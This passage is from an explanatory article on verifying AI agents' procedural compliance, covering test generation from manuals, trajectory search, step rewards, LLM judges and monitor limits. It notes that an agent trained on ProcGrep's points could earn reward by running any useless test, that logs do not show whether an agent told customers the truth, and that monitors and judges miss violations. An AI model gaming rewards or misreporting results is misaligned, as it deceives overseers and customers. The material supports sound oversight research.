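In the monitor example, the first version of C required the agent to check the inventory and assign a picker, but didn't specify the order. W allowed the assignment only after the inventory check. The solver returned a trajectory that assigned the picker first, and MANTRA added the missing rule to C. This resembles the counterexample method in program sketching, except that either C or W may be wrong. A language model judges which one to repair, and a person can review cases that remain unresolved.

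MANTRA generated 703 test cases from six manuals, including a long handbook on airline cabin safety and a fan wiki for a video game. After automatic validation and a human inspection that removed a few faulty cases, 285 remained. Anand and colleagues found no case in which the language model had invented the same rule in both C and W. The solver searched only trajectories of up to 16 steps, so it could have missed disagreements that appear later.

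Agreement between C and W also doesn't guarantee that a test is complete. Two of the finished tests ask an agent to restore a suspended phone line. One requires the agent to look up the customer's bills first, but the other doesn't mention bills. Both tests passed the check because MANTRA compares each test only with a model of the sampled part of the manual. An agent that skipped the bills could pass one test and fail the other.

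None of the six language models tested complied consistently. In 76% of the failed checks, the agent had left out a tool call that was required or that an ordering rule depended on. A developer can act on a finding like that more easily than on a low overall score.

### Searching trajectories and rewarding them

MANTRA needs a manual, but a developer may only want to know how an agent has been working. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) presents ProcGrep, which converts a coding agent's trajectory into a sequence of labelled actions such as search, read, edit and test. A developer could search for every trajectory in which the agent edited a file and submitted its work without running a test. The search uses no language model, so it always gives the same answer, and it takes about a millionth of a second per decision.

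Oderinwale reports that ProcGrep's searches were perfectly accurate and that language models did far worse, but the comparison used ProcGrep's own matches as the correct answers. Its perfect score was therefore guaranteed and doesn't show whether the labels describe the agent's actions correctly.

Developers can also use these patterns as rewards for steps. Oderinwale wrote this example:

| Pattern in the trajectory | Points |
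|---|---|
| At least two searches or file reads before the first edit | +0.10 |
| Any edit | +0.15 |
| A test within five steps of an edit | +0.25 |
| A submission | +0.10 |
| A test before the first edit | +0.10 |
| Five edits in a row | −0.15 |
| A first edit with no earlier search or read | −0.05 |

Agentless, the fixed workflow for repairing software, scored 0.60 with Claude 3.5 and fixed 40.7% of the bugs. Claude 4, working more freely, fixed 59.0% but scored only about 0.35, mainly because ProcGrep found no tests soon after Claude 4's edits. Claude 4 did much of its work through the command line, so ProcGrep may have missed tests run there. If the labels were right, the agent that fixed fewer bugs would receive the higher reward.

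Oderinwale calls the points relatively arbitrary and did not train a model on them. An agent trained on them could earn 0.25 by running any test, however useless, after an edit. The developer would then need a check on the test's content, which is much harder to write than a search for the word "test".

### The author's mistakes

Both checks and procedures take expert work to write. For CXBench, Yu and colleagues extracted 55 obligations from regulations and merged them into 53 *rule cards*. Each card states when an obligation applies, what the agent must do and what evidence would show that it did so. Three senior software engineers reviewed every card and settled disagreements by discussion and vote. The researchers caution that passing the benchmark doesn't establish legal compliance. Someone will also have to update the cards when the regulations change.

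People who write procedures forget cases, as the shop's owner forgot the burnt heater. Such gaps account for almost all the forbidden trajectories that ContrAgent missed in the SOPBench recordings. When Xiao and colleagues gave it perfect information about whether the forbidden action had succeeded, its detection rate rose by only 0.3 percentage points, so a better monitor would barely have helped.

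The opposite mistake is to leave out something that should be allowed. Cao and colleagues found τ-bench tasks whose definitions omitted legitimate ways to help the customer. An agent that used one of these could lose marks because the database didn't match the expected result.

Steps can also fit together badly. Schabert and Peters had to correct a procedure that placed the escalation decision before the check for whether the case was already resolved. *Lean4Agent* (2026) gives an example in which one step gathers evidence and the next uses it to write an answer, but the second step requires a summary and a list of passages that the first never produces. Each step looks reasonable on its own, but Lean4Agent finds the mismatch before the agent runs because the procedure's author must declare what each step needs and supplies.

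If two rules conflict, an agent may follow either. *LLM-as-Code* points out that a model given both rules in its prompt settles the conflict by sampling, not by precedence, and that each added rule competes with the others for the model's attention. The shop might tell its agent to answer every customer within a minute and also to wait for an employee before any large refund. Unless the owner says which rule comes first, the agent could wait in one case and pay in the next.

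When software enforces a procedure, a mistake in the software affects every case it applies to. Suppose the refund rules allow refunds for 30 days after delivery, but the owner's software counts the 30 days from the order date. A customer whose parcel takes three weeks then has only nine days to return it. An agent that only reads the procedure might notice the discrepancy and ask an employee. If the software enforces the steps, every customer with a slow parcel gets the wrong deadline, and every trajectory looks compliant.

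This consistency does make the fault easier to trace once somebody suspects it. The complaints would all involve slow deliveries, and the owner could fix the problem for everybody by correcting one line. An agent that misjudged the deadline only occasionally would do less harm, but the owner might never find the cause.

### Procedures drafted by language models

A language model can write a first draft of a procedure in minutes, so the author's job changes from writing to reviewing. Kang and colleagues had one model draft PolicyGuide's graphs and another check them for faults. The second model's checklist covers missing rules, wrong numbers, weakened conditions, steps in the wrong order and requirements the agent cannot meet.

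People still find problems in model-written drafts. In *Beyond IVR* (2026), five contact-centre workers independently reviewed ten procedures that a model had drafted. They checked whether each procedure had a clear start and end, whether the agent could reach every step, and whether the conditions made sense. Only four of the ten received approval from all five reviewers, and seven received approval from at least four. The reviewers also judged whether each procedure was difficult enough for a benchmark, so some rejected drafts might have been usable in a call centre.

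Weakened conditions are especially easy to miss. When Sharma and colleagues compared ten rules extracted by AgentPex with the original instructions, nine were fully supported. The tenth was in the instructions, but the model had left out the condition limiting when it applied. In the shop, the same mistake could turn "refund opened goods if they are faulty" into "refund opened goods". A reviewer who checks only whether the rule comes from the policy might approve the shortened version.

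One safeguard is to test a drafted rule on past cases. *Agent Gym* (2026) describes a system for processing invoices in which a model proposes a rule to correct a mistake. Ordinary code applies the rule to a sample of cases, always including the one that went wrong. If the rule would also change cases it shouldn't, the system narrows it by adding conditions such as the vendor's name or a range of amounts. This limits unintended changes, but the narrowed rule could fix one vendor's invoices and leave the same mistake in other vendors' invoices.

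The shop's owner can leave the wording, the graph and many of the consistency checks to software. The owner still needs to compare every number and condition with the refund rules, decide which rule takes priority in a conflict, and try the procedure on unusual past cases such as the heater. They also have to decide whether the refund rules themselves are the ones they want. A model can copy an unfair deadline exactly, and a second model that compares the draft with the policy will find nothing wrong.

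### When a tidy log misleads

A complete log can give reviewers false confidence. Cao and colleagues explain that an ordinary trajectory log records which tools the agent called and with what inputs, but doesn't show whether the agent told the customer the truth about the results. A manager who sees every step ticked off may check less carefully than one who has no checklist and has to read the conversation.

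In CXBench, exact rules checked the order of events, tool permissions and confirmations, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, judged the conversation. In 329 of the 466 runs with a correct result and a process violation, only GPT-5.6 Sol detected the violation, so a reviewer who relied only on the exact rules would have passed those runs.

The language model's approval was not very reliable either. An expert reviewed 120 trajectories that the researchers had used to develop the judge. The reported error rates imply these counts:

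| Judge's verdict | Expert agreed | Expert disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Process passed | 23 | 10 |
| Process failed | 83 | 4 |

The expert disagreed with ten of the judge's 33 passing verdicts but only four of its 87 failing verdicts. The judge may do worse on trajectories that were not used to develop it.

A procedure's diagram has similar limits. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) examined workflows built with n8n, a tool for connecting models to other software. The files show which outside services a model's output can reach and where a person must approve something, but not what the model will decide when given a real request. Most of the workflows passed the model's output to further actions without an explicit human check.

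Supporters of procedures can reply that removing the steps wouldn't make the log more accurate. A reviewer with only a goal and a correct result would have passed all 466 of the CXBench runs, including the 137 that the exact rules caught. The figures also suggest that a reported failure is usually worth investigating, but a pass only means that the checks found nothing.

Sharma and colleagues warn that developers will start to ignore alerts if a tool reports every clumsy phrase alongside every skipped identity check. They recommend ranking violations by severity and grouping repeated ones. The shop could have software confirm the order lookup and the approval in every case, and have an employee read a random sample of the cases that passed. The employee would concentrate on item 3 and compare the agent's choice with the customer's complaint and the refund rules, since the log doesn't include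 that comparison.
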